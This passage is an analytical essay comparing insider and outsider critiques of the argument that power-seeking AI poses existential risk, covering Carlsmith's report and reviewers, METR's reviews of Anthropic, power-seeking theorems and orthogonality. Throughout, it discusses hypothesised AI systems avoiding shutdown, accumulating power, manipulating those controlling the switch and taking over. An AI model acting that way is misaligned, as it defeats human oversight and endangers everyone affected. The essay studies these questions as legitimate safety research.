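Some of the philosophers had ties to effective altruism. Thorstad and Tarsney had both worked at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre that grew out of the movement and received money from Open Philanthropy. Levinstein had been a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. These three are each part insider and part outsider. Wallace, a philosopher of physics, looks like the clearest outsider of the four.

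Garfinkel's estimate of 0.4 percent is lower than three of the philosophers' estimates and the superforecasters' 1 percent, so insiders' objections are not always mild. He continued to favour more work on AI safety, so his support for the field did not stop him from judging this argument severely.

Both Garfinkel and Thorstad also disputed the idea that most goals give a capable agent reasons to seek power. In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel called this the least convincing part of the case. He was also wary of saying that an AI has "objectives". He suspected that many specialised systems working together, much as people do in a company, might pose different problems from a single system that plans everything. But he gave alignment difficulty a probability 150 times higher than Thorstad's. Someone who read only Garfinkel would have seen the objection but not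 known that another careful reader considered it almost fatal.

The philosophers and the insiders had the same median on timelines, 65 percent, although the philosophers should have been more sceptical if people who leave the debate early mostly doubt its early steps. The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty, and much less confident about every later step. Trammell's filter would suggest the reverse. One explanation is that people who agree to review a long report on AI risk are not the ones who dismissed the idea at once. The superforecasters also answered in 2023, after ChatGPT had made advanced AI seem closer.

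### Does multiplying lower the estimate?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares called the report clear, extensive and well-reasoned. His complaint about multiplying probabilities, which had greatly impressed Sempere's circle, is that people feel overconfident when they give any premise a very high probability. The more premises an argument has, the more this reluctance lowers the result. If six premises each deserve 97 percent, the probability that all six are true is 83 percent, but a reviewer who never goes above 85 percent for any premise would get at most 38 percent.

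Soares also thought the argument for survival should be the one with many steps. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with an 80 percent probability, humanity has a 74 percent chance of avoiding it. If survival instead requires six things to go right, at the same probability, the chance of survival is only 26 percent. This arithmetic doesn't show which description fits the world better.

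Eli Lifland made a similar complaint with an analogy to board games, in which good players look for positions likely to lead to a win. He thought reviewers should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody will deploy an AI that disempowers humanity. The report's wording instead encourages them to think about one dangerous system or set of systems, and so to forget how many developers there may be. For example, if 20 developers each have an independent 5 percent risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 64 percent.

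Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. His report warns that people may be reluctant to give high probabilities and may not properly imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true. He also notes that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, so multiplying the premises' probabilities gives a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But he points out that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen for its conclusion to be true.

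Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. When he turned the premises into reasons for optimism, he got a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. He admitted this was a weak check because he had grown used to the original six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent. In reply to Lifland, he agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where nobody deploys such systems, but he thought a broader focus on good outcomes would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing AI that does what it is told.

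The reviewers' figures roughly indicate how large the bias might be. Garfinkel's probabilities multiplied to 0.4 percent, which surprised him because he would have guessed a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent. The superforecasters' median probabilities multiply to about 0.2 percent, while their median estimate of the overall risk was 1 percent. However, the product of the medians need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' products.

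Multiplying therefore seems to give answers up to about five times lower than people's overall impressions. But those impressions may be too high. Forecasters often split a question into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. A fivefold bias would also explain little of the difference between Garfinkel and Soares, whose estimates are almost two hundred times apart, so most of their disagreement must be about the premises.

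### The superforecasters' record

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for the superforecasters' review. The superforecasters were paid to consider the whole argument, so their review comes closer than most surveys to the fair test that Trammell's model requires. They were still not a random sample, and one reader of the results suspected that some were effective altruists.

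The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises multiply to 42 percent, twice Carlsmith's 21 percent. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5 percent, compared with his 25 percent. They accepted more of the case that dangerous systems would be built than Carlsmith did, but thought people would very probably stop those systems before they took over. They also gave only a 40 percent chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. That judgment depends partly on what makes a future good, and a record of accurate predictions gives them no special authority on that.

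Carlsmith moved his own estimate only somewhat towards these reviewers' estimates. Their arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions decades away. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worried less than he did.

More recent forecasts give another reason to question the superforecasters. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. For instance, superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July.

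Forecasters did better in an earlier survey of predictions for 2025, where Epoch AI found that the median forecasts were mostly close to the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best result was 40.7 percent. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

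Todd's results are most relevant to timelines, and to some extent to incentives, because the companies' revenue shows how much people will pay for capable AI. The superforecasters were already confident about both. Raising timelines and incentives to 100 percent would lift the product of their medians only from about 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Their estimate is low because of the probabilities they gave to large failures and disempowerment, and an error about revenue is little evidence about whether AI systems will seek power. The error may matter indirectly, since faster progress leaves less time to notice and correct failures. A superforecaster who was relying on decades of gradual adjustment would have good reason to raise the probabilities of large failures and disempowerment too.

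### Who chose the reviewers

Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, selected the people who reviewed his draft and paid for the superforecasters' survey. Under the instructions that came with Garfinkel's answers, reviewers were to send their comments to Open Philanthropy, which planned to pass them on to Carlsmith by default. They could also send private remarks separately and speak to Carlsmith while reading. These arrangements make sense for improving a draft, but they might discourage a reviewer from calling the whole project misguided.

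Some reviewers had also helped with the report. Carlsmith thanked Garfinkel and Soares, among others, for earlier input. Garfinkel wrote that he would probably have changed his mind about more points if he had not already come across them in drafts and conversations. His review therefore probably understates how much the report could change a newcomer's views, and some of his objections may have led to changes before anyone else saw the text.

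An academic economist who studies AI also wrote a review but declined to let Carlsmith publish it in the same format, so outsiders can't tell whether the economist was alarmed, dismissive or wary of attaching numbers to the premises. The comparison includes so few academics that one more strong sceptic could have changed the overall impression.

The published reviews include Thorstad's risk estimate of 0.00002 percent, and Carlsmith publicly answered reviewers' comments. He also acknowledged in his report that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already concerned about it, and that this probably distorted his thinking in ways he could not fully correct.

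### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

AI companies now publish their own arguments about how dangerous their models are. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed several of Anthropic's. METR's staff are insiders in the AI safety community, but here they were reviewing arguments that the risk was low. Reviewers who take the danger seriously are well placed to challenge such arguments, as outsiders may be when the argument is for alarm.

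In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR thought too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that AI might greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including results from METR's own evaluations.

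METR had seen more material than the public had. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists material reused from an earlier review, including a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that the company had removed from the public version of a report.

The terms varied between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of their review, but it did neither, and they kept all of their conclusions.

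That October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators needed expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic still chose which organisations to admit.

With this greater access, METR disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could not check most of the evidence behind METR's broader findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence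 METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say when they relied on redacted material.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges compared this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

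METR's criticisms in May and November show that it was willing to contradict Anthropic in public. But they do not resolve the complaint about authority, and both times METR agreed with the company that the overall risk was low. It might have agreed because the risk was low, or because its ties to the company had made it too lenient. A reviewer whom Anthropic had not chosen would need to see the same evidence to find out which explanation is right.

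## What outside academics found, premise by premise

Academics can publish objections to the AI risk argument without anyone in the field choosing them or giving them access, but until recently few did. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that sceptics had made their case mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts, and hardly ever in rigorous scholarly work. In the past few years, however, several philosophers have examined single premises closely, so we can compare their findings with what insiders had already published.

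### Whether machines can surpass people

The insiders' lists contained no objection to the assumption that superhuman AI is feasible, which outsiders have attacked for decades. Trammell's filter predicts this pattern. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was an early sceptic. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that nobody can build a machine with general intelligence, because no mathematical model can capture a system as complex as the human mind. AI progress has probably weakened the feasibility objection more than any other.

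### Rapid self-improvement

The classic version of this premise comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. If this happened fast enough, one AI might get far ahead of everybody else. Yudkowsky expected this to happen, while Hanson doubted it.

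Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that machines may approach human intelligence but argues that nobody has justified the growth that is supposed to follow. He disputes the strong claim that AI's general intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Doubling every two years would take twenty years to produce a thousandfold increase, so most defenders assume faster growth.

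He thinks that such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence, and that several things tend to slow growth. Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but only by spending far more on research, because the productivity of that research fell by a factor of eighteen. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instant and the rest can't speed up, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Physical limits would eventually slow growth too. And exponential increases in computing power have so far produced roughly linear gains in measures such as chess ratings.

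Thorstad also examines two defences. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in ability can have large effects, since Alan Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person but helped to invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom relied on the history of computer hardware, supposing that capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the rising cost of chip research contradicts that assumption.

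The best reply to Thorstad is that ideas do get harder to find, but a better AI also does more research, so progress speeds up if the AI's productivity grows faster than the difficulty. If each doubling of an AI's research ability takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, but the AI doing the work is twice as productive, a doubling that takes 12 months will be followed by one that takes 9 and another that takes 6.75. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the next two will take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. A commenter made the general point on the Effective Altruism Forum under *Summary*, a post summarizing Thorstad's paper, and added that Thorstad's blog had got this wrong but the paper had not.

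Insiders had published both the objection and the reply before Thorstad did. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) was about the returns an AI would get from investing in its own intelligence. Thorstad cites models by David Roodman (2020) and Tom Davidson (2021) that include diminishing returns, and Davidson commented on a draft of Thorstad's paper.

Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have since answered Thorstad in *Rebooting the singularity*. They separate the strong claim he attacks from a weaker one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also defend the strong claim with data on how much software improves when researchers put in more effort. In these models, growth accelerates if the rate of return, r, is above 1, meaning that doubling the research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency.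 A reader checked one of their estimates, for software that solves a standard kind of optimisation problem, and found that they had misreported its 90 percent interval. The corrected interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42, which leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down. A commenter also doubted that many copies of one AI researcher would be worth as many different people, because the copies would share the same blind spots.

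Thorstad himself has become slightly more cautious. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the 2022 version of his paper but "undersupported" in the published one. In the published paper, he also suggests ARC, a set of visual puzzles, as one possible measure of machine intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation launched a third version of the test in March 2026, when the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. A test with a maximum score can't show whether intelligence is growing a thousandfold, but progress this fast makes it harder to call rapid improvement an extraordinary claim.

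Refuting the strong claim would not refute the AI risk argument, because Carlsmith's version doesn't rely on it. Thorstad approves of that change, but thinks it means Carlsmith must also show how AI systems with less spectacular advantages, such as hacking skill, money and influence, could permanently disempower everyone.

### The power-seeking theorem

Many people expect AI systems to have dangerous goals because of instrumental convergence, the idea that things such as staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), the alignment researcher Alexander Turner and four co-authors proved a mathematical version of it.

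A small example shows how the theorem works. An agent faces two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, and the right door leads to a hallway where the agent can choose among three others. The agent stays in whichever outcome it reaches. If someone assigns rewards to the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best outcome is behind the right door three times in four. An agent that always gets the highest reward available will therefore usually go right, even though nobody told it to value having options.

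Turner and colleagues did not need to assume how the rewards are drawn. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is behind the right door. More generally, if the futures available after one choice include a copy of the futures available after another, at least as many of these reassignments favour the choice with more futures as favour the other. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

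They measure an agent's power in a position s by how well it could do from there on average:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total value of acting optimally from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, E is the average over possible rewards, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. An agent in the hallway that moves to an outcome with reward r and stays there gets γr + γ²r + …, which adds up to γr/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r, so the agent's power is the average of the best reward it can reach. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is 1/2 behind the left door and 3/4 behind the right.

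Being switched off is like going through the left door, because a machine that stays off has only one future. So for most rewards, the best policy is to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents".

### What the theorem leaves out

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent may find something useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Supporting the AI risk argument requires showing that many AI systems would want power badly enough to disempower humanity to get it. But the theorem is about keeping options open, and by "power"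 it means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, which would also be useful to an agent that wants to save the whales.

He also offers a counterexample, which he calls Dreamland. Engineers replace the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states, where the machine counts sheep and can never leave. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would now choose to go there. In the door example, the engineers could split the outcome behind the left door into nine harmless variants. The best of the twelve outcomes would then be behind the left door three times in four, so the agent would usually go left.

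If this worked, the danger would be easy to fix. If it didn't, the likely reason is that an intelligent agent would see that the nine variants are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with that answer, but it implies that the number of outcomes behind a door does little to predict where the agent will go. Critics of the counting argument for scheming had similarly complained that its result depends on how one divides the possibilities.

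Thorstad's broadest objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, regardless of what it would do if someone shuffled them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two numbers were swapped, but he doesn't think he avoided this just by luck, because people get their values from learning and upbringing. Listing more crimes would increase the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Likewise, training doesn't assign an AI's values at random.

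Turner had noticed this gap himself. Before the 2021 paper, he softened an early claim in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, calling one of his results "a bit tautological". In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that rewards shape a network's habits during training but need not become what the network pursues. If so, a theorem about agents that get the highest possible reward reveals little about trained networks. He later wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper because it might mislead people on this point.

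*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) set out five challenges to theorems of this kind two years after Turner's post, so an insider saw the main problem first. Another insider, Grace, had also anticipated the distinction between wanting power and wanting it no matter what it takes, by arguing in 2022 that most goals don't make a takeover worthwhile. Dreamland seems to be original to Thorstad.

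In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that a rational agent with random desires would still lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep its options open. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Academics disagree about parts of this list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, disputes the claim that a rational agent has to preserve its goals.

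Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the best reply to these critics, though he concedes a good deal to them. He assumes that an agent has preferences about final outcomes, but that we don't know what they are. On his account, an agent is more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. He proves that if one option allows everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the extra range extends in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that option and will accept some risk to get it.

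But he also proves that no definition of power can predict an agent's choice between every pair of options. Suppose there are four outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The second lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the rest should take the first option, because it is then certain to be content, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second option, because it gives a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. So we can't tell which option gives more power without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

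The one important exception is near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome could get close to the one it most wanted, whatever that was, so most goals would make such power attractive unless gaining it required very large sacrifices. Instrumental convergence may have little predictive value in a world of many competing AI systems and people, where nobody can hope for such dominance.

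Tarsney's result connects two premises that critics usually treat separately. The case that an AI would try to take over is strongest if one system is likely to get far ahead of everyone else, so evidence against rapid self-improvement should also reduce confidence that AI systems will seek dangerous power. He leaves open how likely trained systems are to have the relevant goals and how well their goals will match ours. He writes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be "more than enough to worry about".

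### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If he is right, an AI could become far cleverer than people and still care only about paperclips. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people who rely on this thesis use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people say that an AI will outdo humans at everything, they mean general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on whether goals are worth having. But they mean only skill at finding means to a given end when they say that intelligence can serve any goal.

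Müller and Cannon think the argument fails if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout. They argue that an AI with general intelligence might reconsider its interest in paperclips, and that no one has shown that an AI with only a narrower kind of intelligence could outmatch humanity.

The AI researchers Richard Loosemore (2014) and Ben Goertzel (2015) had made a related complaint. Thorstad calls it the "wise fool" problem, because the AI is supposed to be wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to grasp why it shouldn't. Loosemore rejected the field's fears. Goertzel was partly an insider, since he had once been research director at the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Here, critics outside the mainstream of AI safety seem to have published the objection first. Insiders had thought about the issue, though, and Yudkowsky had begun by assuming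 that greater intelligence would turn out well.

The usual reply is that understanding a moral reason is different from caring about it. Swindlers often know why swindling is wrong. An AI that examined its goals would judge them by the values it already had, and might approve of them. A takeover may also require only planning, hacking and persuasion, which are all skills at finding means to an end. Müller and Cannon need to show that reflection would tend to improve an AI's goals, and they haven't. But the orthogonality thesis shows only that a brilliant AI with terrible goals is possible, which is less than some of its users want to prove.

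Thorstad informally tested how modern systems understand goals by giving GPT-4o a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. GPT-4o refused and said that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. This is good evidence that a language model would not misread the order as Russell feared. It is much weaker evidence about motives, because a system with a different hidden goal would have reason to give the same answer. In his 2024 paper on the theorems, Thorstad treats moral understanding and moral motivation as separate questions, and says that anyone who expects AI systems to lack moral motivation needs to argue for that.

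### Whether society would absorb AI

The last step of the AI risk argument is that AI systems would prevail over people. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the most developed outside case against this step. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning those methods into products, and the slower process of people and organisations learning to use the products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations will want to see a system work well on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones.

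People would then have many chances to catch a misaligned system before it had much power. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely largely on methods people already use to control complicated machinery and one another, such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and emergency stops.

Hanson and Christiano had already made parts of this case by arguing that change would be gradual, and even Yudkowsky expected slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly add a detailed account of why adoption takes time and how people could use that time.

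Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the closest anyone has come to the in-depth sceptical case that Nielsen could not find in 2023. In *ASI existential risk*, published the same month, Nielsen (2025) wrote that the best sceptical response is that institutions deal with technological problems as they arise. Narayanan and Kapoor give that response much more support than he had found for it, but their essay is still not a point-by-point rebuttal.

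They are also less reassuring about Nielsen's greatest worry, a cheap recipe for mass destruction. His example of a likely user is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made and released sarin gas in the 1990s. Hospitals and banks may take decades to adopt AI, but that wouldn't delay such a group. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse outside the AI model, much as email filters catch fraudulent messages however they were written. Nielsen agrees that safeguards inside a model are easy to remove. But he doubts that outside defences would always be ready in time, and recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an expert on explosives, told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off.

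Adoption so far looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, though less than two years is a short test of a forecast about decades. In October 2026, a pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments began in Utah. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then review decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample, *Becker's Hospital Review* reported that month. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues reported that scientists were saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, but 41 percent of them had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. US unemployment was still only 4.0 percent in November, according to HRD America (December 2026).

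The growth in AI's abilities fits the essay less well. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to leave people far behind, as it has in chess, on few real-world tasks. Mathematical research now looks like such a task. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). Progress on ordinary paid work has been fast too. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best AI agent matched a human professional on 2.5 percent of freelance projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

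The essay also predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. These predictions are useful to watch because an AI trying to take over would probably need both abilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption is least reassuring about the AI companies themselves. A hospital may wait years before trusting a new model, but the company that built it can use it for AI research the same day, and that is where any fast self-improvement would happen.

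### Three arguments from the popular press

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed and tested three common sceptical arguments. According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and biased decisions, which suits technology companies. Swoboda and colleagues checked whether talk of extinction had caused the effects that critics describe, and found the argument largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI had risen about eightfold, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. California's governor had signed bills against deepfakes while vetoing one about catastrophic risk. Even if the argument were sound, it would be a reason to talk about something else and would not show that any premise was false.

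According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI is dangerous only because people are careless, malicious or short-sighted, so we should work on those failings instead of on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this claim becomes trivial if every harm that began with a human decision counts as frailty. They also reply that preventing the relevant mistakes may require studying doomsday scenarios, which the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

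The Checkpoints Argument is the most relevant to the AI risk argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give it resources and perhaps weapons, and fail to switch it off, and they could stop it at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues accept that choices made before a superintelligence exists could matter a great deal, and cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development as an attempt at such a choice. They doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets and manipulate the people in charge of the switch.

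That is a fair answer to critics who assume superintelligence for the sake of argument, but it would be a poor one to Thorstad, who doubts that AI will get such powers, or to Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people will keep control of the systems they build.

### How far outside they are

Many of these academics have close ties to the people they criticise. Thorstad wrote the early version of his singularity paper at the Global Priorities Institute, which published both that version and his 2024 paper on the theorems in its working-paper series. He had moved to Vanderbilt University by October 2025, when he appeared on Into AI Safety, a podcast for people interested in the field, in the episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. Tarsney also worked at the institute, and Ward and Semler's paper came out of a project there. Gallow wrote *Instrumental Convergence?*, an early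 draft of his paper, on a fellowship from the Center for AI Safety, which organised a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Müller had surveyed AI experts with Bostrom. One of the seven people who assessed the popular arguments works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause.

Landgrebe and Smith are clearly outsiders, and so were Narayanan and Kapoor when they wrote their essay. Most of the others are mixed cases, whose work exists partly because institutions worried about AI risk funded or hosted it. That support did not soften Thorstad's criticism, as his review of Carlsmith's report shows, but it may have affected which premises received attention. The philosophers with ties to the field mostly examined self-improvement and power-seeking, which insiders already considered central, while the fullest argument about how institutions adopt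 technology came from two computer scientists without such ties.

The table shows who published each point first. It counts mixed cases as outsider work, which gives the highest reasonable estimate of the outsiders' contribution.

| Premise | Insiders published first | Outsiders and mixed cases published first | Both missed or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI is feasible | No objection in the lists by Grace, Garfinkel, or Belrose and Pope | Dreyfus, and later Landgrebe and Smith, argued that machines could not match human intelligence | How fast AI would advance by 2026, which most forecasters underestimated |
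| AI will improve itself rapidly | Yudkowsky, Roodman and Davidson studied diminishing returns | Thorstad showed how little evidence Chalmers and Bostrom had for sustained growth | Whether the returns to AI research are high enough for growth to accelerate |
| AI will seek power | Grace doubted that a takeover is worth the cost, and Turner that trained systems resemble optimal agents | Thorstad devised Dreamland, Gallow worked out what random desires imply, and Tarsney proved that power cannot rank every choice | Which goals training actually produces, and what risks an AI would take to gain power |
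| High intelligence can go with bad goals | Bostrom separated intelligence from final goals | Loosemore described the wise fool, and Müller and Cannon the two senses of "intelligence" | Whether an AI that understands morality will act on it when its other goals conflict |
| Society will fail to stop it | Christiano argued for gradual change, and Yudkowsky expected slow adoption | Hanson argued for gradual change before Christiano, and Narayanan and Kapoor explained how slow adoption could preserve control | How much slow adoption helps if AI companies are the first to use their own systems |

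## Reviews of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and of AI 2027

Academic critics mostly assessed the premises of the AI risk argument one at a time. In 2025, insiders published two texts that gave critics more to assess at once, and people on both sides examined them closely. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario, appeared in April with a forecasting model whose code anyone could run. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September.

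Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Training rewards an AI for how it behaves, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. In an example from the book's online supplement, developers train an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, and would most likely end up with a mixture of such preferences. Once it is far more powerful than people, it will pursue those preferences and kill everyone as a side effect. Engineers can test their safety methods only on AIs too weak to overpower people, and the methods must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to do so. The argument doesn't require AI to improve very quickly, so Thorstad's case against rapid self-improvement would not refute it.

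### What the reviewers objected to

Many insiders accepted most of the book. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted to add only the word "probably" before "dies". According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Byrnes agreed with about 90 percent of it and thought its conclusion would hold despite his objections to some of the reasoning. Clara Collier was harsher in *More Was Possible*, writing that some examples didn't quite make sense and that Yudkowsky and Soares never fully explained some of their premises. She and the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, also complained that the two had done too little to update their old arguments for modern machine learning.

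Joseph Carlsmith, whose *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticises the claim about alien motives, has pointed to a difference between training and evolution. Natural selection could not make animals care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of it. AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so human concepts are at least available to shape what they want.

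The most hopeful insider was Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger and effective altruist. He gave a 90 percent chance that people will eventually build superintelligent agents, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training will then fail to align them, and a 30 percent chance that better methods will fail too. He also gave a 40 percent chance that people won't shut the systems down after a near miss, and an 80 percent chance that the systems could defeat humanity. The product is 2.6 percent, which he still considered appalling, and he urged readers to work on alignment.

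Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered him in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Like Soares, Harms distrusts estimates made by multiplying many moderate probabilities. He showed that this method can also make the risk look high. Someone who knows little about any particular year might give humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which implies a 63 percent chance of extinction. Harms also named routes to disaster that the five stages leave out, such as a gradual loss of power to AI systems that outcompete people. Bentham's Bulldog had considered misuse separately and given it 8 percent.

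Harms defended the authors' confidence by saying that they became pessimistic over many years of looking for solutions and failing to find any. He thought a non-expert would be making a mistake to finish such a short introduction as pessimistic as its authors. This means that a non-expert cannot check much of what makes the authors so sure.

Outsiders were more inclined to reject the whole method of argument. Neil Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* in the magazine *Reason*, asked for extraordinary evidence and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares offered a series of thought experiments. Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objected that the argument proves too much, because if a change in how minds form their values is enough to destroy everything worthwhile, then our descendants' cultural change should be a catastrophe too. He suspected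 that Yudkowsky and Soares overlook this because they think culture matters little compared with DNA.

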